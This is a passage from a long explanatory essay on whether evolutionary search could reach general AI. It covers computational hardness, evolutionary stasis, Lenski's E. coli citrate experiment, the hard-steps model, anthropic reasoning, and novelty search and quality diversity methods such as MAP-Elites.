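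Guerzhoy's objection is convincing. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), van Rooij described the theorem more carefully in a talk, presenting the problem as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. The qualification matters because practical methods do make additional assumptions. The networks that learned ImageNet had a structure suited to photographs, which made the problem much easier for them than for a method with no built-in assumptions. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is possible, and nobody has proved that human behaviour is easy to learn.

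The proof also applies less broadly to evolutionary search than its conclusion suggests. It would cover a search that scored candidates by how well they reproduced examples of human behaviour, but it would not directly cover one that scored them by something else, such as survival in a simulated world.

Worst-case results rule out a search that works quickly on every problem, so any search that finds general AI in a reasonable time has to use some structure in that particular problem. The results do not show whether that structure exists. Guerzhoy compares this with a family of logic puzzles in which no known method solves every puzzle quickly, although puzzles with at most two options in each condition can always be solved quickly.

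Structure alone may not be enough either. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) calculates how long a population takes to find genetic sequences that encode a new function. On many landscapes, this time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even when selection favours the right direction over a broad region. So even if the score generally improves on the way to general AI, the search could still need far too many steps.

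## What natural evolution shows about stasis and escape

Worst-case proofs cannot show how often a real search gets stuck. Life on Earth is the longest evolutionary search on record, and many species have kept much the same form for hundreds of thousands of years or more. This looks like evidence that evolution spends much of its time on local optima, although other things can also keep a species from changing.

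### Species that stay the same

In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed that a species changes little after it first appears in the fossil record, and that most change comes in short bursts when a new species branches off. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, and it challenged the assumption that species usually change slowly and steadily. Palaeontologists call the long periods of little change "stasis". *Approaches to Macroevolution* identifies the key feature of stasis as negligible net change in a species' form, so a species in stasis can still be improving in ways that don't show in its bones or shell.

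Palaeontologists argued for decades over which fossils fitted the pattern, partly because they had only verbal descriptions to compare. *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis* (Hunt, 2007) used statistics to test 251 series of measurements from 53 lineages, ranging from plankton to mammals. A steady trend fitted best in 5% of the series, a random walk in 49%, and stasis, meaning fluctuation around a fixed value, in 46%. *Simple versus complex models of trait evolution and stasis* (Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard, 2015) allowed for more complicated histories in a larger collection. About 63% of those series showed stasis for at least part of the time, but stasis fitted best less often in longer series.

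So stasis is common but usually ends. It is still puzzling, because living populations can evolve quickly when conditions change. Biologists have several explanations, only some of which involve a local optimum.

One explanation for stasis is stabilising selection, in which individuals far from the current best form leave fewer offspring. *Convergence in the size and frequency of macroevolutionary peak-shifts* (2026) describes models in which a species stays near a local optimum for up to about a million years, while the optimum keeps moving slightly. The species may therefore adapt continually with little net change. Over longer periods, lineages diverge through rare, large shifts to new optima. Hunt and colleagues simulated traits that followed a record of past global temperatures, and the simulations reproduced important features of the fossil pattern.

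Constraint is another possible cause of stasis. A mutation that improves one trait may damage another, or the variation needed for a change may never arise. The wings of fruit flies have kept nearly the same shape across the whole family, even though flies within a species vary enough for the shape to evolve. *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings* (2026) reports measurements of 91,632 offspring from 2,110 parents and attributes the stasis mainly to stabilising selection. *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* (2026) proposes that selection acts mainly on wing size, which restricts shape because the two are linked. Wing shape has evolved about 10,000 times more slowly than expected from chance alone. The second paper's simulations, which used arbitrarily chosen settings, slowed its evolution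 by a factor of about 100, so they do not yet account for the whole effect.

A lineage may also stall for lack of opportunity. Mammals lived alongside the dinosaurs for over 100 million years, mostly as small animals, and diversified greatly after the dinosaurs' extinction left many ways of life vacant. Their surroundings had changed, so "stuck on a local optimum" describes the early mammals poorly.

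Extinction can make the fossil record look more static than the conditions that species faced. De Lisle, Punzalan and colleagues (2020), in *Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts*, modelled optima that sometimes move faster than a population can adapt. Populations facing the largest moves die out, so the survivors are disproportionately those whose optimum stayed nearby.

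The number of lineages in a search also matters. *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism* (2022) estimates that large directional changes in the mammal family tree accumulated at a constant rate of about 0.125 per lineage, so the total grew as lineages multiplied. Even if most lineages are stuck at any given time, a search with enough of them can keep producing escapes, and life has had millions of lineages. In our own lineage, *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (2022) finds four phases of stasis and directional change in brain size from *Australopithecus* to modern humans.

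### Thirty thousand generations without citrate

Fossils record only form, but with bacteria, biologists can also measure fitness and rerun evolution. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain. Each day his laboratory moves 1% of every population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and the bacteria go through between six and seven generations before the next transfer. Every 500 generations, the laboratory also freezes samples that it can revive later.

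The liquid contains a second possible food, citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. No population evolved the ability to use it for more than 30,000 generations, but one had done so by generation 31,500. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that this took 15 years, and that after 30 years only that one of the twelve populations had evolved the ability. The citrate users came to dominate their population and then diversified.

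The long delay could mean that the change required one extremely rare mutation, or that an earlier mutation had to come first. Blount, Borland and Lenski tested this in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli* (2008) by reviving frozen ancestors of the successful population and letting them evolve again. If one rare mutation were enough, the original ancestor should have been as likely to produce it as its later descendants. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells descended from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Later samples repeatedly produced citrate users. Blount and his colleagues concluded that by generation 20,000, well before any cell could grow on citrate, some mutation had made the ability easier to evolve.

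That earlier mutation was a stepping stone. If the researchers had scored the bacteria on growth with citrate alone, its carriers would have scored zero, like every other cell, and the search would have been on a plateau. Biologists call this kind of dependence on an earlier step historical contingency. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* (2021) traces it to interactions between mutations, where one helps only if certain others are already present.

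Competition also played a part. The first citrate users could barely grow on citrate, so they had little chance while large improvements in glucose use were still spreading. Leon and colleagues concluded that the innovation depended on the population keeping its potential to evolve until competition subsided.

A later experiment makes the 31,500 generations weaker evidence that citrate use is hard to evolve. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*, grew *E. coli* in liquids with citrate and little or no other food. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, with the first necessary mutations appearing in as few as 12 generations. Lenski's bacteria received fresh glucose every day, so selection for using citrate was much weaker. The same innovation can therefore take a search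 far longer to find when selection hardly rewards it than when the reward is strong.

Meanwhile all twelve populations kept getting better at living in their flasks. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, measured fitness by growing evolved bacteria in competition with the ancestor. They then compared two curves for fitness w after t generations, where a and b are constants fitted separately for each curve:

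- **With a ceiling:** w = 1 + at/(t + b)
- **Without a ceiling:** w = (1 + bt)ᵃ

The first curve levels off at 1 + a. The second, a power law, rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit, and it fitted the data better. When Wiser and his colleagues fitted it to only the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted the later measurements well. By generation 50,000, the average population was growing about 70% faster than the ancestor in these contests. The populations had not visibly reached a local optimum, even in a nearly constant environment, though 50,000 generations are not enough to rule out a ceiling.

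Gains of this kind slow down over time. Under the power law, the percentage gained between generations 25,000 and 50,000 would take another 50,000 generations to repeat. A curve that looks smooth can also include long pauses. In *Innovation in viruses* (2024), many of the 1,800 simulations of evolving genomes produced curves that at first seemed to follow a power law. A closer fit showed that 1,043 of the simulations alternated between short bursts and long periods of stasis, while only 253 were still best described by a power law. The other 504 stayed flat, all of them in constant conditions.

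Eleven of Lenski's twelve E. coli populations grew fitter over 30 years without ever using citrate, a plentiful food in their flasks. Rising fitness is therefore poor evidence that a search will find a major innovation, and general AI would presumably need many such innovations.

### Harmful steps in a digital world

Software can record every mutation as it happens, which nobody could do for the *E. coli* populations. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Programs earned extra processing time by carrying out logical operations on numbers, with smaller rewards for simpler operations. The hardest operation, "equals", compares two numbers bit by bit and outputs a one wherever they match.

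The "equals" operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When Lenski and colleagues removed the rewards for all the simpler operations, "equals" evolved in none of 50. But no particular simpler operation was essential, and populations reached "equals" by different routes.

Some of these routes went through fitness valleys. Lenski and colleagues traced a successful program's ancestors one mutation at a time and found mutations that were harmful when they appeared but later became part of the new ability. In one lineage, the mutation immediately before the one that produced "equals" sharply reduced fitness. When they reversed that mutation in the successful program, the program could no longer perform the operation. The disadvantaged line had survived just long enough to acquire the next mutation, as valley-crossing theory predicts for narrow valleys.

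Avida therefore supports the view that evolution can get past local optima, but only for a world whose designers knew the goal and could reward useful parts of it. Without those intermediate rewards, the same search failed every time, and nobody has an equally reliable list of the simpler abilities that lead to general intelligence.

### Did evolution need luck?

These experiments are tiny compared with the history of life. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of that history to argue that intelligence is very hard to evolve. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and by current estimates the Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in roughly another billion years. Carter saw no reason why the time evolution needs should be similar to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, humans would probably have appeared earlier in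 the Earth's history. If it usually took far longer than a planet has, it would evolve on very few planets and tend to appear late on those.

He explained the difficulty with a small number of "hard steps", each essential and each expected to take longer than the time available. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Some locks should take under a minute, and others should take ten or a hundred hours. Nearly every attempt fails, but in the rare ones that succeed, the hard locks all take about the same time on average. Someone looking only at those times could not tell a lock that should take ten hours from one that should take a million years.

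A short calculation shows why. If each step has a small, constant chance of happening per year once the previous one is complete, the chance of completing n hard steps by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed at some point in their habitable time T, the share that have already succeeded by time t is therefore:

share = (t/T)ⁿ

The difficulty of the steps cancels out, so only their number matters. For the Earth, t is about 4.5 billion years and T about 5.6 billion. With one hard step, about 80% of successful planets would have finished as early as the Earth did. With seven steps this falls to around 21%, as Hanson calculated, and with twenty to about 1%. The timing is therefore evidence against a long series of lucky escapes, but it cannot show that any single escape was likely. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million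 years since humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor. Luck would then have played little part in the most recent stage of our evolution, unless that one step was the one that produced human intelligence.

In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) question whether there were any hard steps. The five most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and the gaps between them average about 840 million years, which fits Carter's model well. But Mills and colleagues point out that an event can look unique without being improbable.

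Other lineages may have made the same innovation and died out without a trace. Plants and most algae can photosynthesize because an ancient cell absorbed a bacterium. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago, but before biologists discovered this, they long thought it had happened only once. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would not know about them. Alternatively, the first lineage to succeed may prevent others from following. For example, early life eventually filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life could have started again.

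Mills and colleagues explain the late arrival of humans mainly by the slow change of the Earth. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only the last 9% of the planet's history. On this account, unsuitable surroundings held evolution back for much of its history, and a computer search would avoid that delay if programmers could supply suitable surroundings from the start.

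They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. The wait for a suitable atmosphere explains only why a step did not happen sooner, not how difficult it was once it became possible. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025) defends Carter's model partly because it gives the simplest explanation for the absence of any sign of intelligent aliens. The paper also mentions that evolution might have needed a great many innovations, each leading predictably to the next but taking time. Evolution would then not have needed luck, but a computer search might still have to go through much of the same long sequence.

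### Reasoning from a planet where it worked

The existence of humans does not by itself show that intelligence was easy for evolution to reach, because Earth is a biased sample. Every civilisation that evolved will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, even in Shulman and Bostrom's hard case, where this happens on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. They call this an observation selection effect.

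The conclusion to draw instead depends on an unsettled philosophical question, which Shulman and Bostrom introduce with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes in a numbered room. If someone who knows all this finds that their room is one of the first ten, how likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of the group of observers they belong to. Before seeing their room number, they should think heads and tails equally likely. Everyone gets one of the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred does after tails, so seeing one of those room numbers makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour possibilities in which more observers exist. Tails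 creates 100 times as many people, so it starts out 100 times as likely, and seeing the room number then makes heads and tails equally likely.

The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions give very different results for the evolution of intelligence. Under self-sampling, if the group consists of evolved intelligent beings, the fact that humans exist supports neither the easy view nor the hard one, since every member of the group comes from a planet where evolution succeeded. Self-indication favors the easy view by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that view implies that many more beings like us exist. Hardly any evidence about biology could outweigh that. Even if other evidence made the hard view a trillion trillion times as probable, someone who accepted self-indication should still consider it very unlikely.

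Supporters of self-indication may accept this, but it is hard to trust a principle that can settle a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. By the same reasoning, a person who gave any probability above zero to the universe containing infinitely many observers like them would become certain of it. Self-indication also does not favour the easiest possible evolution, because if intelligence arose very quickly everywhere, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours.

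Self-sampling gives more weight to evidence from life's history, especially from abilities that evolved outside our own ancestry. The selection effect guarantees only that everything human intelligence required evolved at least once in our own line, not that intelligence evolved in others. Moravec pointed to intelligence in octopuses, whose line separated from ours at least 560 million years ago and started from a very primitive nervous system. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, hide food and deceive potential thieves. Without any training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which last shared an ancestor with us about 100 million years ago, are another example.

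This is good evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck. It is less certain that evolution can get from there to human intelligence without such luck. In slides on the same subject, Shulman gives two ways luck could still have played a part. Human intelligence may be a hard step from the level of a crow or a chimpanzee, or the brain of the common ancestor may have been unusually easy to extend. Eyes show how the second could happen. They evolved many times, but all use light-sensitive proteins inherited from a shared ancestor.

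No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that such intelligence is hard to evolve. The first species to reach it may prevent others from following, and biologists still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. Other animals may also think in ways that could never develop into human intelligence, just as a chess program cannot become a general intelligence by getting better at chess.

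The record fits a search that was often slow and may have needed a few lucky events, but it is hard to reconcile with one that needed hundreds. Evolution was also not a search for intelligence, and natural selection often worked against it. In a dangerous environment, for example, an animal that will probably die young has little time to benefit from learning. Improvements in intelligence would then spread slowly, and later improvements that depended on them would be delayed. As with citrate in Lenski's flasks, an innovation that selection barely favors can take a very long time to appear. The billions of years that evolution took to produce human intelligence are therefore weak evidence about how long a search would take if it selected for intelligence directly.

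## Searching for novelty and diversity to escape local optima

Selecting directly for a goal can speed up a search, but it can also trap the search in a local optimum. Novelty search avoids this by ignoring the goal and rewarding only unfamiliar behaviour. Quality diversity methods still score candidates on the goal, but each candidate competes only with others that behave similarly. Both approaches have beaten ordinary evolutionary search on deceptive problems. Both usually depend on somebody deciding which differences in behaviour matter.

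### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, begin by describing each candidate's behaviour in numbers. For a robot in a maze, they used the coordinates of the place where it stopped. The behaviour space is the set of all possible descriptions, so in this case it is simply the floor of the maze. The program then gives each candidate x a novelty score:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [d(x, μ₁) + d(x, μ₂) + … + d(x, μₖ)]

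Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours most similar to the candidate's among the current population and an archive of earlier candidates, and d measures how much two behaviours differ. With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores 2, while one that stops 20, 25 and 30 units away scores 25.

The candidates with the highest scores become parents, and any that score above a set threshold also go into the archive. Without an archive, the population could drift back and forth between the same few places. According to *BR-NS* (2021), several earlier studies suggest that an archive makes novelty scores more reliable and helps the search cover the behaviour space more evenly.

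Searching for novelty can lead to harder behaviours because the easy ones run out. A two-legged robot can score well at first by falling over in a new way. Once the archive contains most of the ways to fall, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

### A maze that defeats its own objective

Lehman and Stanley tested the method in two mazes, using a simulated robot controlled by a neural network. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest obstacles, and four showed the rough direction of the goal. They evolved the networks with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. One version selected for novelty, another for closeness to the goal when time ran out, and a third selected at random. They ran each version 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

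In the easier maze, selecting for novelty and selecting for closeness both succeeded in every run, but selecting for novelty took 18,274 evaluations on average and selecting for closeness took 56,334. In the harder maze, selecting for novelty succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, after an average of 35,109 evaluations. Selecting for closeness succeeded in only three runs, and selecting at random in four.

The harder maze has dead ends that lead towards the goal. A robot at the end of one may be only a short distance from the goal, with a wall in between. The real route first leads away from the goal, so when robots are scored by their distance to the goal, one that has completed the first part of the route scores worse than one in a dead end. Selection then removes the robot on the right route and keeps the stuck one. Under novelty search, robots that end up in the dead end soon stop scoring highly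 because others have already ended there, while a robot that stops in an unvisited corridor becomes a parent.

NEAT already protects networks with unusual structures from competition, but the version that selected for closeness still got stuck. Different networks can behave alike, so a population can be genetically diverse even when all its robots end up in the same corner.

A second experiment used a two-legged walking robot, with its behaviour defined as its position at one-second intervals. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance. The best single walker reached 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with selection for distance. More than 40% of the runs that selected for distance ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. Lunging forward and falling covers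 some ground straight away, whereas early forms of a rhythmic step often make the robot fall sooner.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search does not reward improving a solution it has already found. Lehman and Stanley mention a later study of the same maze in which novelty alone found solutions fastest, but novelty combined with a score found more exact ones. Quality diversity methods use both novelty and a score throughout the search.

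The best-known of these is MAP-Elites, which ELM used to evolve its Sodarace robots. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the general version. A person chooses a score and a few features, then divides each feature into ranges, and every combination of ranges is a cell in a grid. As in Sodarace, the algorithm copies a randomly chosen candidate from the grid and changes the copy. The changed copy goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the candidate already there.

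Suppose the program is looking for fast robots, with height and weight as the features, and has filled three of four cells. The numbers are speeds:

| | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 2 |
| Tall | empty | 3 |

It picks the short, light robot, and the copy turns out tall and light with a speed of 1. That is slower than every other robot, but the copy's cell is empty, so the program keeps it. Later it picks this slow robot and makes a copy that is tall and heavy, with a speed of 4. This copy replaces the tall, heavy robot with a speed of 3:

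| | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 2 |
| Tall | 1 | 4 |

A search that kept only its fastest robots would have thrown the slow one away and missed the improvement.

Lehman and Stanley had already developed a related method, novelty search with local competition, in 2011. They reasoned that it makes little sense for bacteria and butterflies to compete with bears on speed, so the method scores each candidate on how far its behaviour is from that of its 15 nearest neighbours and on how well it performs compared with them. The method has no grid, but Mouret and Clune found its behaviour hard to predict because the neighbours keep changing and candidates compete across the whole population on how far ahead of their neighbours they are. An area where no candidate is far ahead may get little attention until leads elsewhere have shrunk.

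Mouret and Clune compared the two methods by evolving networks that take eight pixels as input and output whether there is an object on both the left and the right. The features were the network's connection cost and how far it divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more cells and found better networks for them than novelty search with local competition, random sampling or an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. It also found the best single network, although the ordinary algorithm searched only for that. Novelty search with local competition filled fewer cells than random sampling. Mouret and Clune called their data preliminary and planned to redo every experiment, so the exact ranking is tentative.

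### Goal switching

In the robot example, a lineage that evolved in the cell for tall, light robots took over the cell for tall, heavy ones. Researchers call this goal switching. It offers a way out of a local optimum because, when the design in one cell stops improving, a better one can come from a lineage that evolved under different competition.

Mouret and Clune checked whether the ancestors of their best networks had moved between niches. Most of these networks had a parent with similar features, but many had a parent a medium distance away in the grid. They also traced the full ancestry of four randomly chosen networks, and the lines often passed through many different regions. Successful lines had therefore moved between niches, but they might also have succeeded by staying in one.

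A better test runs a separate search for each cell, so that no lineage can move between cells. Mouret and Clune report that Nguyen and colleagues did this in 2015, and that MAP-Elites found better candidates than the separate searches did. This is good evidence that sharing candidates between niches helps, at least when the niches are similar enough for progress in one to be useful in another.

Go-Explore, a program by Ecoffet, Clune and others, applied a similar idea to video games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, so a beginner is on a plateau. Go-Explore kept an archive of different situations it had reached, returned to one of them and explored from there. It scored far higher than earlier programs. Its best-known version could restore a saved point in the game exactly, which is often impossible outside a simulation.

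### What theory says about diversity

Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, calculated how long MAP-Elites takes to find the best bit string when it groups strings into cells by their number of ones. On any problem where the score depends only on that number, the average time grows no faster than n² log n for strings of length n. These problems include OneMax, the fitness valleys and the trap function from earlier.

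For 100 bits, a formula in the proof gives an upper limit of about 283,000 copies, whatever the shape of the valley. The ordinary loop needs over nine times as many for the three-bit valley, and far more for the ten-bit valley and the trap. MAP-Elites avoids these waits because a string with 98 ones competes only with other strings that have 98 ones. It can survive despite its very low score, so the search can cross the valley one bit at a time.

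Maintaining diversity slows the search when there is no fitness valley to cross. On OneMax, MAP-Elites is slower than the ordinary evolutionary loop by a factor proportional to the string's length, because it makes most of its copies from cells far from the optimum.

The advantage also depends on choosing cells that fit the problem. Bossek and Sudholt point out that swapping the meaning of zero and one at some positions invalidates their proof. With the meanings swapped at 50 of the 100 positions, the best string would have 50 ones and share its cell with about 10²⁹ others. The search could then face the same deception inside a single cell. The swap would not affect the ordinary loop, which uses the number of ones only through the score. So MAP-Elites did well in the original version partly because whoever chose the cells already knew that the number of ones mattered.

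The cells also have to be narrow enough for a small change to move a candidate into the next cell. If each cell covers strings with several different numbers of 1s, the search may have to flip several bits at once to leave it. On long strings, each extra unit of width multiplies the time to fill the grid by roughly a quarter of the string's length.

Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) studied more practical problems in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*. In one, a program chooses a limited number of items, and each item adds less value the more the program has already chosen. Placing sensors is an example, because a new sensor often covers ground that others already cover. Qian and colleagues compared MAP-Elites, with the number of chosen items as its only feature, to an ordinary algorithm with the same population size and mutations, so the two differed only in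 which candidates competed with each other.

MAP-Elites reaches at least 63% of the best possible value in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. On some versions of the problem, the ordinary algorithm needs exponential time to get much past 50%. Qian and colleagues proved a similar gap for set cover, the problem of covering a collection of elements with the fewest sets or at the lowest total cost. These results are stronger than those for artificial valleys because the problems have practical uses. But they show only that ordinary search fails on some versions, and the number of chosen items is again an obvious feature to use.

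### Choosing what counts as different

Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search could fail in a maze too. When they removed two outer walls from the harder maze, robots could wander off into empty space, and novelty search succeeded in only five of 100 runs. A robot could keep scoring as novel by stopping at slightly different places outside, without learning how to get through the maze. Selecting for closeness to the goal succeeded in two of 100 runs.

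A large number of features need not cause the same problem. In the original walled maze, Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its position at 200 moments instead of one, which gave a behaviour space with 400 dimensions. Novelty search still solved the maze about as quickly as before. They suggest this is because NEAT starts with simple networks, which produce simple, regular paths long before chaotic ones. Since novelty search performed poorly with only two dimensions when the walls were removed, the number of features seems to matter less than how many useless behaviours are easy to reach.

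A description can also leave out too much. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, because a robot on the right route could have the same description as one in a dead end. Rounding positions to a four-by-four grid did less harm because distant places still had different descriptions, though the search took about three times as many evaluations as it did without rounding.

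*Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (Coiffard, Templier and Cully, 2025) used MAP-Elites in another maze to compare three ways of describing the robot's behavior. The search solved the maze within 200,000 evaluations when it used the robot's final position, and in about 900,000 when it used average readings from the robot's laser distance sensors. It was ineffective when it used the share of time that the robot's bumpers touched a wall. The maze and the algorithm were the same in all three cases, so whether the search got stuck depended on which description the researchers chose.

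The number of features is a more direct problem for MAP-Elites, because its grid has a cell for every combination of feature ranges. With 10 ranges per feature, two features give 100 cells, six give a million and ten give ten billion. A million evaluations, about as many as each of ELM's Sodarace runs used, could fill at most 0.01% of a ten-feature grid. Nearly every new candidate then lands in an empty cell, so the program keeps almost all of them and they hardly compete.

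*Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) describes how to divide the space into a fixed number of irregular regions instead. This limits the size of the archive, but as the number of features grows, each region has to cover more kinds of behaviour. Vassiliades and Mouret also argue that the best candidates from different regions tend to be genetically similar, much as successful species share many traits. They tried to use this similarity to reduce the large number of evaluations that MAP-Elites needs.

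Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue in *Novelty search* that the method behaves, in the long run, like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. This is useful because nobody can sample behaviours directly, and randomly chosen networks may nearly all behave alike. But if the behaviour space has M equally likely regions and only one contains the solution, uniform sampling takes M attempts on average. That is feasible for the floor of a maze but not for a space with 10²⁰ regions.

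*Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) uses the same simplification to study searches that work on related tasks. To find all of N particular regions among M, a search needs M × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) attempts on average, or about 5.2 million for 100 regions in a million. Two searches can save effort by sharing what they find and dividing the space they share. Splitting a region equally halves the work for each search, which helps in a space of moderate size but makes little difference to exponential growth.

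Novelty search may do more than sample the behaviour space uniformly. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) hypothesise that it keeps favouring candidates whose offspring behave in varied ways, even after it has reached every part of that space. If so, a long search could produce candidates that adapt easily to a new task, even if it never solved the original one.

### Learned descriptions and gradients

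If choosing the right features is the main difficulty, a program could try to learn them. Coiffard and colleagues built on AURORA, a method in which a neural network compresses a record of each robot's movements and sensor readings into a few numbers. The search uses those numbers as its behaviour space and retrains the network as new kinds of behaviour appear.

Nearly all the early robots are bad in similar ways, so the network learns to distinguish between kinds of failure. Coiffard and colleagues tried two remedies in a version called AURORA-XCon. They trained the network to place robots with similar scores close together, and they occasionally deleted a random 95% of the archive, always keeping the best robot.

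They also added gradients in three of their four tasks. In gradient-assisted quality diversity, a separate network learns to predict performance, and the search uses it to estimate which small changes to a robot's connections would help. Some offspring then receive informed changes instead of random ones. These are the median results of 20 runs, where a higher number is better and 0 in the maze means reaching the goal:

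| Method | Four-legged robot in a maze | Running robot | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection for the score only | −15.82 | 4,722 | 1,345 |
| Gradients only | −15.87 | 5,037 | 3,275 |
| Diversity and gradients, features chosen by people | −3.83 | 6,713 | 3,809 |
| Diversity and gradients, learned features (AURORA-XCon) | −3.16 | 6,951 | 5,115 |

The maze results are the most relevant to local optima. Following gradients without diversity left the robot as badly stuck as ordinary selection did, even with about 170 times as many updates to its predictions as the diversity methods had. Adding diversity brought the robot most of the way to the goal, although the typical run still did not reach it. Learned features did about as well as features chosen by people in the maze, and significantly better in running and walking.

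Learning the features takes extra work, however. In a simpler maze without gradients, AURORA needed 1.5 times as many evaluations as MAP-Elites with final position as its feature, and AURORA-XCon needed three times as many. Of the two remedies, grouping robots by score improved running and walking, while mass extinctions helped in the mazes, so someone facing a new problem would not know in advance which to use.

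The networks in these tasks had at most about 20,000 adjustable numbers, far fewer than a modern language model has. Their behaviour was also easy to record, since a robot's movements already contain most of what matters. It is less clear what a program should record to learn a useful description of reasoning.

Other recent work replaces the simple grid or applies it to new material. Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dominated Novelty Search* that a grid works poorly when the space of possible behaviours has no limits, too many dimensions, or gaps and odd shapes. They propose a different rule for which candidates compete. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to evolve problems rather than solutions, keeping a varied collection of difficult but solvable ones to train a language model. *DEI* (2026) evolves programs that fight each other inside a simulated computer memory.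 It still sorts them by two features that people chose, one based on a program's length and survival time and the other on how much of the memory it touches.

When a language model proposes the changes, more novelty may not help. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found that frequent small improvements predicted how well the search did, but the novelty of a model's candidates did not significantly predict it.

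A search for general AI would probably resemble the maze with missing walls more than the closed one. A program can behave differently in endless ways without becoming more intelligent, and nobody has a short list of features that distinguish these variations from real stepping stones. Lehman and Stanley suggest limiting the search with a minimum requirement, much as organisms can live in very different ways provided they reproduce. In the open maze, for example, the search could ignore any robot that left the building. A requirement for general AI would be much harder to write, because it would have to exclude trivial variations while allowing early stepping stones that may show little sign of intelligence.

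## Whether open-ended systems keep producing new things

Once novelty search has sent robots to every corner of a maze, it has nothing interesting left to find, so it stops innovating even though it has escaped every dead end. A search that had to reach general AI through a long series of unplanned inventions would have to avoid running out of new things to find as well as getting stuck in local optima. Evolution on Earth has kept producing new things for billions of years. No computer system has come close, though some have kept innovating much longer than others.

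### Artificial worlds

Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike processes in software, have been trying for decades to build systems that never stop producing new things. One of the best-known attempts is Tierra, which Thomas Ray described in 1991. In Tierra, small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for memory and processing time. Ray gave them no goal. According to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, an article by The Brighter Side of News, parasites still evolved that relied on other programs to reproduce, followed by resistant hosts and then by hyperparasites that exploited the parasites.

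Avida runs its programs in isolation from one another and rewards them for performing logical operations from a fixed list. Once a population can perform every operation on the list, selection can still make its programs more efficient, but it no longer rewards new operations.

Tierra had no such list to exhaust, but it did not keep producing new things either. Russell Standish wrote in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2003) that researchers widely believed the version he studied did not show open-ended growth in complexity. He suggested that complexity might matter because simple organisms can take only so many forms, so a process that never gets beyond them soon runs out.

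In 2017 Stanley and colleagues wrote that even novelty search and quality diversity methods were "destined to stop producing anything interesting within days of launching". A walking robot, for example, has a limited number of sensible ways to walk. The search can keep producing new jittery gaits almost indefinitely, but none would be as interesting as the first bird.

### What counts as new

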